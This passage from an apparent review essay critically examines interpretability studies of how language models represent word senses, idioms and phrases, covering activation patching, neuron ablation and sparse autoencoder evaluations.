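Scott and colleagues also swapped the ambiguous word's vector between sentences, one layer at a time. In most of the sentence pairs, the clue comes before the ambiguous word, as in "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". After each swap, they counted how many of the model's ten most likely words matched its top ten for the sentence the vector came from. For homonyms, the overlap was 23–34% after swaps in early layers, 66–79% in middle layers and 95–97% in late layers.

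The researchers take the late-layer result as evidence that these vectors determine the output even though the vectors have moved closer together, but that result is close to guaranteed. The paper doesn't state where in the sentence they read the prediction. It must usually have been at the swapped word itself, because after the last layer a change at "bank" can no longer affect any other position, including the end of the sentence. The model computes the word after "bank" directly from the vector at "bank", so swapping that vector after the last layer reproduces the other sentence's prediction exactly, as it would for "cat" or "France".

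Swaps in the middle layers are more informative because the remaining layers can still attend to the original sentence and could undo the change. They mostly don't, which suggests that much of the relevant context is already in the word's vector by then. Swapping an early vector has little effect, presumably because the vector contains little context and later layers add it from the surrounding words. Some overlap would occur without any swap, since the researchers accepted pairs whose top ten words overlapped by up to 40%. Still, these results are good evidence that all three models add context to a word's vector over the early and middle layers, and that their predictions depend on it.

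It's less clear that the context concerns the word's meaning. "Arm" is a noun in "She broke her arm playing soccer" and a verb in "They decided to arm the guards", so different words can follow it for grammatical reasons alone.

In a third experiment, Scott and colleagues set the activations at one layer to zero and measured how much of the difference between the two contexts remained in later layers. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer removed nearly all the difference in both the vectors and the predictions. In Llama, the distances between vectors fell by only 4–14%, but the differences between predictions almost disappeared, even when a late layer was zeroed. The researchers could not explain why Llama was different. Zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the model has computed up to that point as well as what the layer itself added, so the results are weak evidence about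 what any particular layer does.

Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, avoid the problem of reading the output at the patched word. Their prompts ask a model to label sentences such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry" as literal or metaphorical, and the label comes several words after "dry". Patching the last position before the label had a large effect. They point out that this is expected, since the model predicts the label from the vector at that position. Patching at "dry" or at the full stop after it also had a large effect, which the setup doesn't guarantee, because the information still had to travel from those positions to the label.

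They then looked for a small part of the vector at the full stop that would be enough to change the label. The method replaces the contents of this part with the average for the other label, much as the washing operation replaces a shirt's cleanliness score. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing a 16-dimensional part changed the label as intended for 79% of test sentences.

This goes further than swapping whole vectors, because it shows that changing one small part of the representation can be enough to change how the model treats many different adjectives. But that part represents metaphor in general. It doesn't distinguish "dry" as in wit from "warm" as in a welcome, so it isn't a feature for one sense of one word. It might even represent only the label that the model is about to give. Li and colleagues could also use such interventions to push models towards more metaphorical or more literal explanations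 of an adjective's meaning, which is evidence against this.

### Idioms and their literal meanings

Idioms are an extreme case of collision, because the meaning of "kick the bucket" has nothing to do with kicking or buckets. In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 245 idioms that also make sense literally. They gave models unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Words like "old" and "sick" fit the figurative meaning, while "angry" and "mad" fit the literal one. For each meaning of an idiom, they used a larger model to choose 20 next words and added up the probabilities that the model under study gave to those words.

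Most of the experiments used Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers ablated an early attention or MLP layer at the idiom's words by replacing its output there with the average over all the idiom sentences. This made the figurative words less likely and the literal words more likely. For attention, the contrast was largest in layer 1 (counting from 0), where the total for the figurative words fell by 0.30 and the total for the literal words rose by 0.16. From about layer 4 onward, ablation at the idiom's words made almost no difference. Ablating the same layers had much less effect on paraphrases such as "He would die because he was so", except at layer 0, which seems to matter for all text. Three other models from the Llama and Qwen families showed a similar pattern.

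Oh and colleagues conclude that the early layers retrieve the figurative meaning and suppress the literal one. The evidence for retrieval is strong, but suppression is harder to establish this way because the model's next-word probabilities must add up to 1. If "old" and "sick" lose probability, other words must gain it. Words that fit the literal meaning, such as "angry", could therefore become more likely even if the layer had never suppressed that meaning.

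A patching experiment provides somewhat better evidence. The researchers took the activations of the early MLP layers and of 20 attention heads from the idiom sentence and inserted them into "He would kick the container because he was so". On average, the figurative total rose by 0.17 and the literal total fell by 0.29, while patching random components changed each total by less than 0.01. Because the literal total fell by more than the figurative total rose, the listed figurative words can account for at most part of the literal words' loss, though figurative words outside the list might account for the rest. The effect varied greatly between idioms.

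#### Two routes to the prediction

The early layers may weaken the literal meaning, but they don't erase it. Oh et al. traced how each meaning gets from the idiom to the end of the sentence. It can pass through the next word, "because", or go directly, with the last position attending to the idiom.

To test the route through "because", they replaced the vector at that word with the one from a paraphrase. A vector from the figurative paraphrase raised the figurative total by up to 0.17, and one from the literal paraphrase lowered it by up to 0.10. To test the direct route, they replaced the vectors at the idiom's words but restored the original vector at "because". Vectors from the figurative paraphrase lowered the literal total by up to 0.25, while vectors from the literal paraphrase lowered the figurative total by only 0.10.

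So the figurative meaning seems to travel mainly through the word after the idiom, and the literal meaning mainly along the direct route. But the direct route can also carry a figurative meaning when the idiom's own position contains one, since inserting the figurative paraphrase into that route also raised the figurative total by up to 0.20.

When the researchers added a sentence before the idiom, the model used that context in its early layers. After a sentence about a man whose breath rattled at every step, ablating early MLP layers lowered the figurative total by up to 0.62. After a sentence about a vending machine that had swallowed his coins, the same ablation still lowered it by up to 0.33, so the model partly retrieved the figurative meaning even when the context pointed to the literal one. Attention in layers 3 to 7 seems to correct for this, since ablating it in the literal context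 made the figurative words more likely.

#### How the words of an idiom combine

Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, studied how the words in eight idioms interact in Gemma 2 2B. For "That was a piece of cake", Gomes compared the vector at "cake" with the vector at the end of "That was easy". By layer 4, their cosine similarity was about 0.6. It stayed below about 0.45 when "slice" replaced "piece" or "cupcake" replaced "cake", so the similarity depended on the exact idiom and not just on its literal meaning.

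Gomes then used path patching, which changes the information passing along a single connection in the model. One connection at a time, he replaced the information from the idiom with information from the altered phrase and recorded which replacements substantially changed the similarity. The important interactions between words occurred mostly in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5. Nearly all of this happened at the idiom's last word, as expected in a model that processes text from left to right.

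A few heads were involved in several idioms, and one in layer 2 mattered for six of the eight. Gomes found that this head matches each pair of words separately, so the model must have learned each pair rather than a general way of recognising idioms. A head compares a query vector from the current word with a key vector from each earlier word, and attends most where their product is highest. With "bucket" as the current word, the product was 72 for "kicked", 50 for "hit" and 10 for "missed". With "boat", it was 70 for "missed" and 18 for "kicked".

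The study is small, and some of its choices are subjective, such as how large an effect has to be to count. It also measures success by similarity to a single paraphrase. Still, Gomes located the retrieval of figurative meanings in the first few layers, and so did Oh and colleagues, who used different models and methods.

### What this implies for stored phrases

The idiom studies support the idea that models can store a phrase as one unit. Attention first combines information from the words at the last word, and then the figurative meaning appears, with a large contribution from MLP layers. Kaplan and colleagues proposed the same sequence for single words split into several tokens. Oh and colleagues also make this comparison, and describe the early layers as compressing the idiom into a unified representation.

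A model that handles "washing machine" in this way would add the stored meaning of the appliance at "machine" without replacing the meanings of the individual words. The vector at "washing" would stay in the model's working memory with whatever meaning the earlier words gave it, and later words can attend to it directly, as they do to the literal words of an idiom.

This could be useful if somebody asks what the machine does, but it could also bring the collision back. In "The dirty washing machine was so", the model may correctly represent the machine as a dirty appliance. If the last position also attends to "washing", though, it could still pick up the idea of cleaning and give more probability to "clean". A probe applied at "machine" would miss this error because it would come from the representation at "washing". The idiom results suggest that this could happen but don't show that it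 does, since "washing machine", unlike an idiom, has no separate literal reading that competes with its ordinary one.

If a head relies on a learned match between "kicked" and "bucket", it probably has no such match for the parts of a new phrase like "carrot-washing machine". The model would need a more general mechanism for new phrases, perhaps like the heads in Pythia that link many different modifiers to their nouns.

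### Does a change in context select a sense?

Context would change a word's vector under either of the rival accounts, and swapping whole vectors doesn't tell them apart. If inserting the vector for "bank" from a river text makes the model predict "of the river", that vector might contain a "riverbank" feature that the model uses in every such text. It might equally contain a blend of water, mud and walking that occurs only in this one. Because the swap transfers the whole vector, it would produce the same prediction in either case.

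Context also changes the vectors of words that have only one meaning. *France or Spain or Germany or France*, a 2026 study of repeated words in lists of alternatives, patched a word's vector from one context into the same word in another, in a wide range of models. The models became more likely to continue in a way that suited the vector's original context. "France" refers to the same country each time, so the vector must have carried information other than the word's sense. When a similar experiment succeeds with "bank", some of the effect may come from this kind of information.

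If the distances between Pythia's vectors match human ratings of relatedness, that alone would not show that its meanings vary gradually, even though the ratings come in degrees. A model with a fixed list of senses could also do well on this test if its distances were short when the sense is the same and long when it is different. To tell the two possibilities apart, one would have to check whether the distances still match the ratings when looking only at pairs of uses that share a sense, or only at pairs that don't.

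A sudden change in output also doesn't show that the model has switched to another sense. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions*, found regions in the residual stream where small changes to a vector barely affect the output. At the border of a region, a small change has a large effect. Similar prompts tend to fall into the same region, and the regions become more sharply defined in larger models and with more training. A vector could therefore move gradually from one meaning of "bank" towards another while the model's predictions changed abruptly. The model would then seem to be choosing from a list of meanings, even if it had no separate feature for either one.

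To settle the matter, an experiment has to change something more specific than a word's whole vector. A "riverbank" feature should be active whatever else the text is about, and changing it alone should change the meaning and leave the rest of the representation intact. Li and colleagues did something close to this for metaphor, but finding such features for each sense of a word, or neurons whose ablation affects only one sense, is a separate problem.

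## Looking for a separate feature for each sense

If a model has sense-specific features, a sparse autoencoder should find some of them. For example, one latent would be active for "space" in a sentence about astronauts, and another for "space" in a sentence about gaps between teeth. Minegishi and colleagues built a test called PS-Eval to check this.

### Comparing the strongest latents

The test uses 1,112 pairs of sentences from Word-in-Context, an existing dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, and a label states whether it has the same meaning in both. It does in half of the pairs. Minegishi and colleagues kept only words that GPT-2 small, the model they mainly studied, treats as a single token. For each pair, they did the following:

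- They ran the model on both sentences and saved its activation at the shared word, by default in layer 4.
- They passed each activation through the SAE, which has 24,576 latents by default.
- They checked whether the same latent was the most active one in both cases.

This gives four possible outcomes, which form a confusion matrix.

| | Same top latent | Different top latents |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | correct | error |
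| Different meaning | error | correct |

Accuracy is the share of pairs with a correct outcome. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top latent, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different top latents. Neither recall nor specificity is very informative alone. An SAE whose latents were active at random would have a specificity of almost 100%, but its recall would be close to zero and its accuracy would be 50%.

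Accuracy improved with the size of the dictionary, up to a point.

| Latents per dimension of the activation | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in layer 4 (%) | 60.1 | 63.3 | 65.9 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Accuracy in layer 6 (%) | 49.8 | 62.0 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 66.9 |

Even the best of these SAEs got a third of the pairs wrong. A public SAE for GPT-2 small had an accuracy of 66%, and most of its errors were on pairs where the word's meaning changed. Its top latent stayed the same in 94% of same-meaning pairs, but also in 62% of different-meaning pairs. A public SAE for Gemma-2-2B did worse. Its top latent stayed the same in 74% of same-meaning pairs and 70% of different-meaning pairs, so whether the latent changed had little to do with whether the meaning did. Minegishi and colleagues think that SAE settings need tuning for each model.

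They also compared activation functions, which determine how strongly each latent responds. The standard one, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest values, and JumpReLU removes everything below a threshold. Researchers introduced the last two to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer latents, but ReLU did best on PS-Eval. In layer 4 its F1 score was 0.76, compared with at most 0.67 for a variant of JumpReLU and 0.66 for TopK. (Precision here is the share of pairs with the same top latent that also have the same meaning.)

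An SAE whose top latent never changed with context would score 0.67. The JumpReLU variant had a recall of 99.5% and a precision of 50%, so its top latent almost never changed. Minegishi and colleagues seem right that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better separation of meanings.

Their conclusion that deeper layers and attention help to distinguish meanings is less secure. They base it on specificity, which rose from about layer 6 onward and was higher for SAEs trained on attention outputs than for those trained on MLP outputs or the residual stream. The conclusion is plausible, since attention brings in the context, but specificity also rises if the top latent changes for irrelevant reasons. The SAEs trained on attention outputs had a lower F1 score, which suggests that their top latent often changed even when the meaning didn't. Minegishi and colleagues themselves warn against relying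 on specificity alone.

### What the strongest latent can miss

The most active latent may have little to do with meaning, a limitation that Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives an example from *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator speaks of "growing grim". Four latents are noticeably active at "growing". By far the strongest responds to "grow" and its inflections. The others respond to words ending in "-ing", words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and verbs involving the body. If the strongest latent often responds to the word itself, the latents that distinguish its senses may be less active ones, which PS-Eval doesn't examine. Low specificity therefore doesn't show that an SAE lacks sense-specific latents.

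*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) breaks down the score a model gives to a word, such as "bug", into contributions from sparse features. Using labelled examples, the researchers chose eight features for each sense, then assigned new contexts to the sense whose features contributed most. The assignments were correct 89.9%, 92.3% and 79.8% of the time in three models, tested on 20, 20 and 13 words respectively. Features chosen with shuffled labels gave lower accuracy.

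So a handful of features is often enough to tell which sense a word has. But the features that supported the insect sense of "bug" relate to insects in general, and may well be active throughout a text about beetles. Such features reveal the topic, which distinguishes the insect sense of "bug" from the software sense but doesn't help with "washing".

Another problem with PS-Eval is that Minegishi and colleagues trained their SAEs by default on sentences from Word-in-Context, a collection so small that an SAE could learn latents for particular words or even particular sentences. When they trained on general web text instead, recall rose and precision fell, which means that pairs with different meanings shared a top latent more often. Training on the test domain therefore made the latents look more sensitive to meaning than they otherwise would. The effect on overall accuracy is probably small,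 since the public SAE for GPT-2 small did about as well as their own.

They also used the logit lens to see which words the top latents made more likely. For "space" in the sentence about astronauts, these included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For the space between someone's teeth, they included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". This suggests that some latents correspond to senses. However, the top latent for "ball" as a dance promoted "oons", "istics" and "park", which complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". It seems to represent the letters b-a-l-l and not a social event. PS-Eval still counts "ball" as a success, as it does "space", because the top latent is different for the ball in a game.

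The labels can also be too strict, because meanings labeled as different may still share a lot, as with saving time and saving photographs. "Washing" is an extreme case, so a shared top latent for the act and the purpose would be a mistake only if the model used that latent to infer that the object had become clean.

### Shared words or shared meanings?

A neuron that is active for text about both lenders and riversides looks polysemantic, and researchers usually attribute this to superposition. But if both texts contain the word "bank", the neuron might just be responding to that word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) aims to distinguish these explanations.

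Ait Hou and Hwa compared pairs of sentences of four types: the same word with the same meaning, the same word with different meanings, different words with the same meaning (synonyms), and different words with different meanings. The 407 words were nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of text in which people have labelled the sense of each word. Each word had at least five sentences for each of two clearly different senses. For each pair, Ait Hou and Hwa measured the cosine similarity between the MLP neuron activations at the target words.

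In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word led to more similar activations than sharing a meaning. The researchers summarise the difference in a ratio:

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

In Llama-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms, a difference of 0.041. The reported ratio was 0.45, which implies a denominator of about 0.09.

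The ratio is easier to interpret if we call the extra similarity from sharing a word F and the extra similarity from sharing a meaning M. If the two effects simply add up, then

R = (F − M) / (F + M)

For Llama-2-70B, F − M is 0.041 and F + M is about 0.091, so F is about 0.066 and M about 0.025. Sharing the word would then account for nearly three quarters of the effect. These figures are rough because they assume the effects don't interact. Ait Hou and Hwa found the interaction was always smaller than 0.04, but 0.04 isn't clearly negligible when the whole range is 0.09.

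#### The comparison with embeddings

Some of this effect is unavoidable, because every occurrence of "bank" starts with the same embedding. Ait Hou and Hwa therefore calculated the same ratio for the embeddings. They reasoned that a higher ratio in the MLP layers would indicate that the effect doesn't come only from the embeddings.

| Model | Embeddings | First MLP layer | Lowest value in any layer |
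|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The MLP ratio is higher than the embedding ratio only in the first layer, and only in models that read from left to right. In BERT and ELECTRA, which read in both directions, it is lower from the start. In every later layer for which the paper gives figures, it is below the embedding ratio, usually by a lot. Ait Hou and Hwa nevertheless take the comparison as confirmation that the effect is not merely inherited from the embeddings. The figures better fit the view that the effect comes mostly from the embeddings and the layers then reduce it.

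This is what we would expect if the layers rewrite a word's vector based on its context. But the ratio stays above zero throughout, so by this measure the rewriting is never complete. This may be partly because a word's vector can't reflect clues that come later in the sentence in most of these models.

### Neurons that prefer one sense

Ait Hou and Hwa also measured how well individual neurons distinguish two senses of a word. For each neuron, they divided the difference between its average activations for the two senses by the variation within each sense. They called a neuron sense-selective if the result was above 2. In GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium, BERT and ELECTRA, less than 1% of neurons in any layer were sense-selective. The highest figure was 1.8%, in the first layer of Pythia-1B.

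More neurons may carry information about senses than pass the threshold. The threshold is very strict, since statisticians usually call a difference of 0.8 large. A feature's direction can also involve many neurons that each have only a slight preference.

One of their own experiments suggests that neurons with only slight preferences can distinguish senses quite well when taken together. They trained classifiers to identify the senses of 20 words from the activations of different groups of neurons. In GPT-2, the accuracy was 89.8% with the most selective quarter of neurons, 88.3% with all neurons and 83.6% with the neurons classed as sense-blind.

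A separate probing experiment gave a much starker contrast. Probes identified the sense 91.1% of the time from selective neurons, 68.9% from random ones and 41.9% from sense-blind ones, but identified the word about 85% of the time from all three groups. However, the researchers had used the sense labels to select neurons. If they also tested the probes on the sentences they had used for that selection, as seems likely, the selection itself produced much of the contrast.

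Ablation is a better test because it shows whether the neurons affect the model's predictions. For 53 words in GPT-2, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of 142 neurons with their averages and measured the change in perplexity, or prediction error.

| Neurons ablated | Sentences with sense A | Sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
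| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result for sense B is clear, since ablating its neurons harmed predictions for that sense and barely affected those for the other. The result for sense A is weaker than it looks, because ablating random neurons changed perplexity on the same sentences by even more, though in the opposite direction. In another measurement, ablating selective neurons reduced the model's accuracy at distinguishing senses from 73% to about 65%, while ablating sense-blind neurons reduced it by less than one percentage point.

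So GPT-2 seems to have groups of neurons that matter more for one sense than for another. The contrast is smaller in larger models. In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating selective neurons changed the output 3 to 5 times as much as ablating the same number of other neurons. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the factor was 1.2 to 2.1.

The last experiment tried to change the model's prediction for one sense of a word without affecting the other. It used ROME, a method that edits the weights of an MLP layer to change what a model has learned. Restricting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised the selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540, and restricting it to sense-blind neurons lowered the score to 0.512. The improvement is statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

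Ait Hou and Hwa also report that removing a few directions from the activations reduced the influence of word form. Removing 20 directions lowered the ratio R by 37% in GPT-2 and by 51% in Pythia-1B. However, these results seem to contain an error, because the paper states that similarity rose for pairs with the same word and fell for synonyms, which would have widened the gap between them instead of narrowing it.

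### Do larger dictionaries separate the senses?

An SAE might separate senses that single neurons mix, which is largely what researchers hope for. Ait Hou and Hwa examined public GPT-2 SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. For each word, they calculated the share of often-active latents that responded about equally to both senses.

| Layer of GPT-2 | Sense-blind, 32,000 latents | Sense-blind, 128,000 latents |
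|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

The share was 19% to 36% in Pythia-410M, so the full range was 18% to 36%. A dictionary with four times as many latents didn't help, and it did slightly worse in four of the five layers.

These latents may not be a defect. A model has to represent which word it has read as well as what the word means, if only to spell it correctly later, so an SAE that describes the activation accurately should have latents for both. It can have a latent that fires on "bank" in any sense alongside separate latents for the riverbank and the financial institution.

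Some sense-blind latents don't track a word either. Ait Hou and Hwa describe one that responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Its automatically generated label was about intensifying adjectives and adverbs. They conclude that it represents word form, but a latent active for so many words can't indicate which of them is present. Counting latents like this one overstates how often SAEs mix up senses.

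Larger dictionaries do seem to help with broader distinctions. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) measured how differently neurons and latents respond to categories such as parts of speech or news topics. For parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B, the average separation on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.34 for the model's own activations, 0.54 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.60 for one with about 65,000. But any latent that is active in only one category gets a perfect score, and a rarely active latent can do this by chance, which may favour larger dictionaries.

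SAEs may also separate broad categories more readily than word senses, because they are trained to reconstruct activations with few latents. Separating nouns from verbs helps with a great many activations, while separating two senses of "cookies" helps only when that word appears. A larger dictionary has room for latents that separate senses, but using that room for other latents may improve reconstruction more.

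*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) changes the training objective instead. A small second SAE is trained to rebuild the main SAE's latent directions from a limited set of shared directions. Training penalizes the main SAE when this reconstruction works well, which discourages latents that are blends of others.

In Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary SAE had one latent for "cookies" in both recipes and web browsers. The new method produced one latent for the food and two for the web technology. For "flash", the ordinary SAE had a latent for anything sudden and brief, and the new SAE had a separate one for Adobe Flash, the old browser plugin. In GPT-2 large, the method separated "too hot" from "me too" and split "let" into inviting ("let's go"), changing the subject ("let me now turn to") and giving permission.

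Levinson looked specifically for latents that had split, so these examples don't show how often the method separates senses. Average improvements were modest. In GPT-2 large, a score for how well descriptions of latents matched their activity rose by 7.6%, while reconstruction became slightly worse. Also, the Gemma SAEs had not finished training.

Even so, the examples show that a model can distinguish a word's senses even when an SAE latent doesn't. The two SAEs for each model learned from the same kind of activations, so the ordinary SAE's training data must also have contained the difference between recipes and browsers. For the same reason, a single SAE latent for "washing" would be only weak evidence that the model treats the act and the purpose alike.

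### The "Apple" test

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that an ambiguous word has all its meanings at once and that context changes only how strong each one is. Their claim resembles Arora and colleagues' theorem that a static vector is a weighted sum of sense vectors, but it applies to transformer activations.

Their general theory is that the parts of a transformer communicate through linear operations, so whatever these operations read must have the same direction in every context. They add that running a word through the model by itself gives the direction for its meaning. A description such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" should then point the same way as "France", even though it doesn't contain the name.

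To test ambiguity, Saurez and colleagues combined descriptions of four fruits and four companies, with 50 for each. "Apple" was in both sets. The descriptions never named the answer. One, for instance, referred to the fruit associated with Newton and gravity. The researchers classified each description by comparing it with the vectors for the names. They got 69% right using a single vector for "Apple" and 65.7% using separate vectors for "Fruit apple" and "Company Apple". They take the similar results as confirmation that both meanings coexist in the word's vector.

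The accuracies can't support this conclusion. Descriptions of Apple make up only a quarter of the combined set, so a classifier could reach 75% without getting any of them right. With a single vector, the test also doesn't require the model to tell the fruit from the company, because "Apple" is the correct answer for both. The version with two vectors does require this, but its labels contain the words "fruit" and "company", which alone could separate the descriptions.

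More importantly, the model never receives "Apple" in a context that determines its meaning. It receives the name alone and the descriptions without the name. The test therefore shows at most that the vector for "Apple" is similar to descriptions of both the fruit and the company, as one would expect for any ambiguous word. It doesn't show what happens to the fruit meaning when the model processes a sentence saying that Apple has released a phone.

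Like the linear representation hypothesis, the general theory doesn't predict the washing-machine error. It implies that "cleaned" has a consistent direction if linear operations read it, but not that the word "washing" always has a component in that direction.

### Does a word have a fixed list of senses?

Most of these tests take their senses from a dictionary or a labelled dataset. If words don't have a definite number of senses, there may be no correct set of latents for an SAE to find. Grindrod (2026) describes three positions on this question in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*.

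According to the sense enumeration view, we store a list of senses for each word. This is the natural account of homonyms such as "bank". Critics object that it treats polysemy the same way, although even ordinary speakers notice the difference and people process the two kinds of word differently in experiments. They also argue that polysemy is open-ended, because speakers can always use a word in a slightly new way.

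The core representation view is that a polysemous word has one central meaning, which context modifies. The meaning continuity view is that the word's possible meanings fill a region of a continuous space, so there are infinitely many of them and none has to be central.

Grindrod argues that transformers combine the last two views. The embedding acts as a core, since it represents meaning and is the same in every sentence. Attention then modifies it, and the architecture doesn't limit the result to a fixed set of possibilities.

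This applies to homonyms as well. The nearest neighbours of BERT's embedding for "rock" include "stone" and "boulder", but also "pop" and "punk". The geological and musical senses have no obvious core meaning in common. Grindrod considers this counterintuitive but leaves open that the embedding may somehow record the ambiguity.

The best argument for a list of senses is that uses of a word fall into groups. For example, "book" can mean a physical object that falls on someone's toe or a text that is its author's greatest. Grindrod notes that the basic continuity view doesn't explain such patterns, although some versions add clusters to the continuous space. The separate latents for "cookies" in recipes and in browsers fit a list well, as does the group of GPT-2 neurons that affected one sense and hardly changed the other.

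The argument from architecture shows only what transformers could do. Even if a word's vector differs slightly in every context, training could still lead the part that represents its sense to take only a few values.

A more promising idea is that SAEs reveal the parts from which a model builds meanings. In the paper on holism, Grindrod first makes the case for this. SAEs rebuild activations by adding latents, many of which people can interpret, and increasing a latent can change what a model writes. Context could then work by adding and removing features. In a sentence about a toy lion, the model might remove "ferocious" and "dangerous" from the vector for "lion" and add "cuddly" and "soft". The model would then be using a limited set of reusable directions to rewrite the vector to fit the context, which would explain how it can understand a new use of a word without a stored sense for it.

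Grindrod ultimately rejects this picture. An SAE's success at rebuilding activations doesn't show that its latents are parts of meanings. Someone could print each English word on its own sheet of paper, cut each sheet into ten strips and rebuild many words from strips they share, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings. People's ability to interpret latents is better evidence, but many latents look nothing like basic ingredients of meaning. One responds to references to air conditioning systems, and another to technical terms about video compression.

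SAE training can also create artificial divisions. If an SAE has a latent for the name "Lily", it can activate one fewer latent on each occurrence by excluding Lily from its latent for women's names. Similarly, an SAE could learn a latent for "washing" that excludes "washing machine" merely because the phrase is common enough to have its own latent. This split would look like a distinction between two senses, but it would result from training the SAE to activate few latents at a time.

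Grindrod instead defends holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. On this view, "king" means what it does because it is close to "queen" and "prince", rather than because it contains "royal" and "masculine". Latents are then additional points in the same network of similarities. Grindrod admits that this works only if there is a countable number of features, while a continuous space has another direction between any two. He responds that most of these directions mean nothing, since we wouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. This is an appeal to intuition, which experiments with intermediate directions could test.

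The objections to treating latents as basic parts of meaning are convincing for current SAEs, but they don't rule out sense-specific features, because a feature can reliably distinguish two uses of a word without being a basic part of either meaning. Whether a word has a fixed number of senses also matters less for "washing machine" than it might seem. In Levinson's example, the web sense of "cookies" had two latents and the food sense had one, but telling web cookies from food cookies doesn't require deciding whether there are two senses or three. Similarly, to interpret "dirty washing machine" correctly, a model needs to distinguish washing as an act from washing as a purpose in a way that later layers can use and that holds up when the surrounding words change.

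## Whether features stay the same when words are combined

A latent that marks a word's sense is of little use if it switches off when an added word leaves that sense unchanged. "Yellow", for example, doesn't change what "shovel" means. If features simply add up, "yellow shovel" should activate every latent that "shovel" does, plus some for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* and found that a large share of the noun's latents are no longer active in the phrase.

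### The yellow shovel test

They first checked that an SAE can pass such a test. They made artificial activations by adding up known directions, with 10, 50 or 100 features in a space of 50 dimensions. Each feature was present 20% of the time, independently of the others. After training SAEs on these activations, they compared the latents active for a pair of features to those active for either feature alone. The overlap between the two sets (shared latents divided by all latents in either set) was mostly between 0.8 and 1. In a larger version, with up to 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, narrow SAEs did badly but wide ones did well, sometimes even with fewer latents than features.

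So when activations are sums of independent features, a wide enough SAE mostly behaves as expected. To test trained language models, Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 chains of phrases, each with one noun and up to five adjectives, mostly for properties such as colour, size and condition. They put each phrase in the same sentence, "This is a shovel", then "This is a yellow shovel", and so on. They recorded only the latents active at the noun, which can reflect the adjectives because it comes last in the phrase. They tested five sizes of Gemma 3 (270 million to 27 billion parameters), GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

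The lost-latent rate is the share of the bare noun's latents that are no longer active after adding k adjectives:

R = |F(t₀) \ F(tₖ)| / |F(t₀)|

Here F(t₀) is the set of latents active for the bare noun, F(tₖ) is the set active for the same noun after k adjectives, and the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". Suppose 40 latents are active at "shovel" on its own. In "yellow shovel", 28 of them are still active, along with 15 new ones. The rate is 12/40, or 30%, because 12 of the original latents are no longer active and the new ones aren't counted.

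The rate was typically between 20% and 60%, whereas it would be close to zero if features simply added up. It tended to rise with depth, levelling off at about 50% in the deeper layers even with a single adjective. Further adjectives raised it by roughly 20 percentage points.

The first adjective disrupted the noun's features the most. Bolik and colleagues suggest that it causes a larger shift in the representation, which later adjectives only refine. A simpler explanation may be that the first adjective separates the noun from the article, which it directly follows in "This is a shovel". A latent that activates on nouns directly after an article would switch off when the first adjective was added, and adding four more would make no difference to it.

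The result for GPT-2 is weak evidence because its SAEs are TopK SAEs, which always keep the same number of latents active. If that number is 32, adding ten latents for "yellow" means dropping ten others. Bolik and colleagues acknowledge that such SAEs cannot pass the test.

The rate also counts every lost latent equally, however active it was. If a latent needs a value of 1 to count as active, a drop from 1.1 to 0.9 and a drop from 20 to 0 each count as one loss. A noun could therefore lose half its latents while its vector barely changed, if most of the lost ones were weak. This may be why Nagar and colleagues found that "red ball" was close to the sum of its words in models' dense vectors.

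### Where the lost latents went

Bolik and colleagues then checked whether the lost latents had been active earlier in the model. They applied the SAE from the layer where a latent was missing to the vectors from all earlier layers. In Gemma 3 270M, few of the latents lost in early layers had been active before, but about 60% of those lost in middle layers had. The share fell again in later layers. It was about 40% in Llama at every depth and about 80% in Mistral. In the Gemma models, these latents had usually been active at the noun itself, not just at another word.

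They conclude that the model still uses many of the lost latents, but the check doesn't establish this. A latent can be active in an early layer without anything later depending on it. Also, "shovel" has the same embedding in both sentences, so a latent that responds to the word itself would be active in early layers with or without "yellow".

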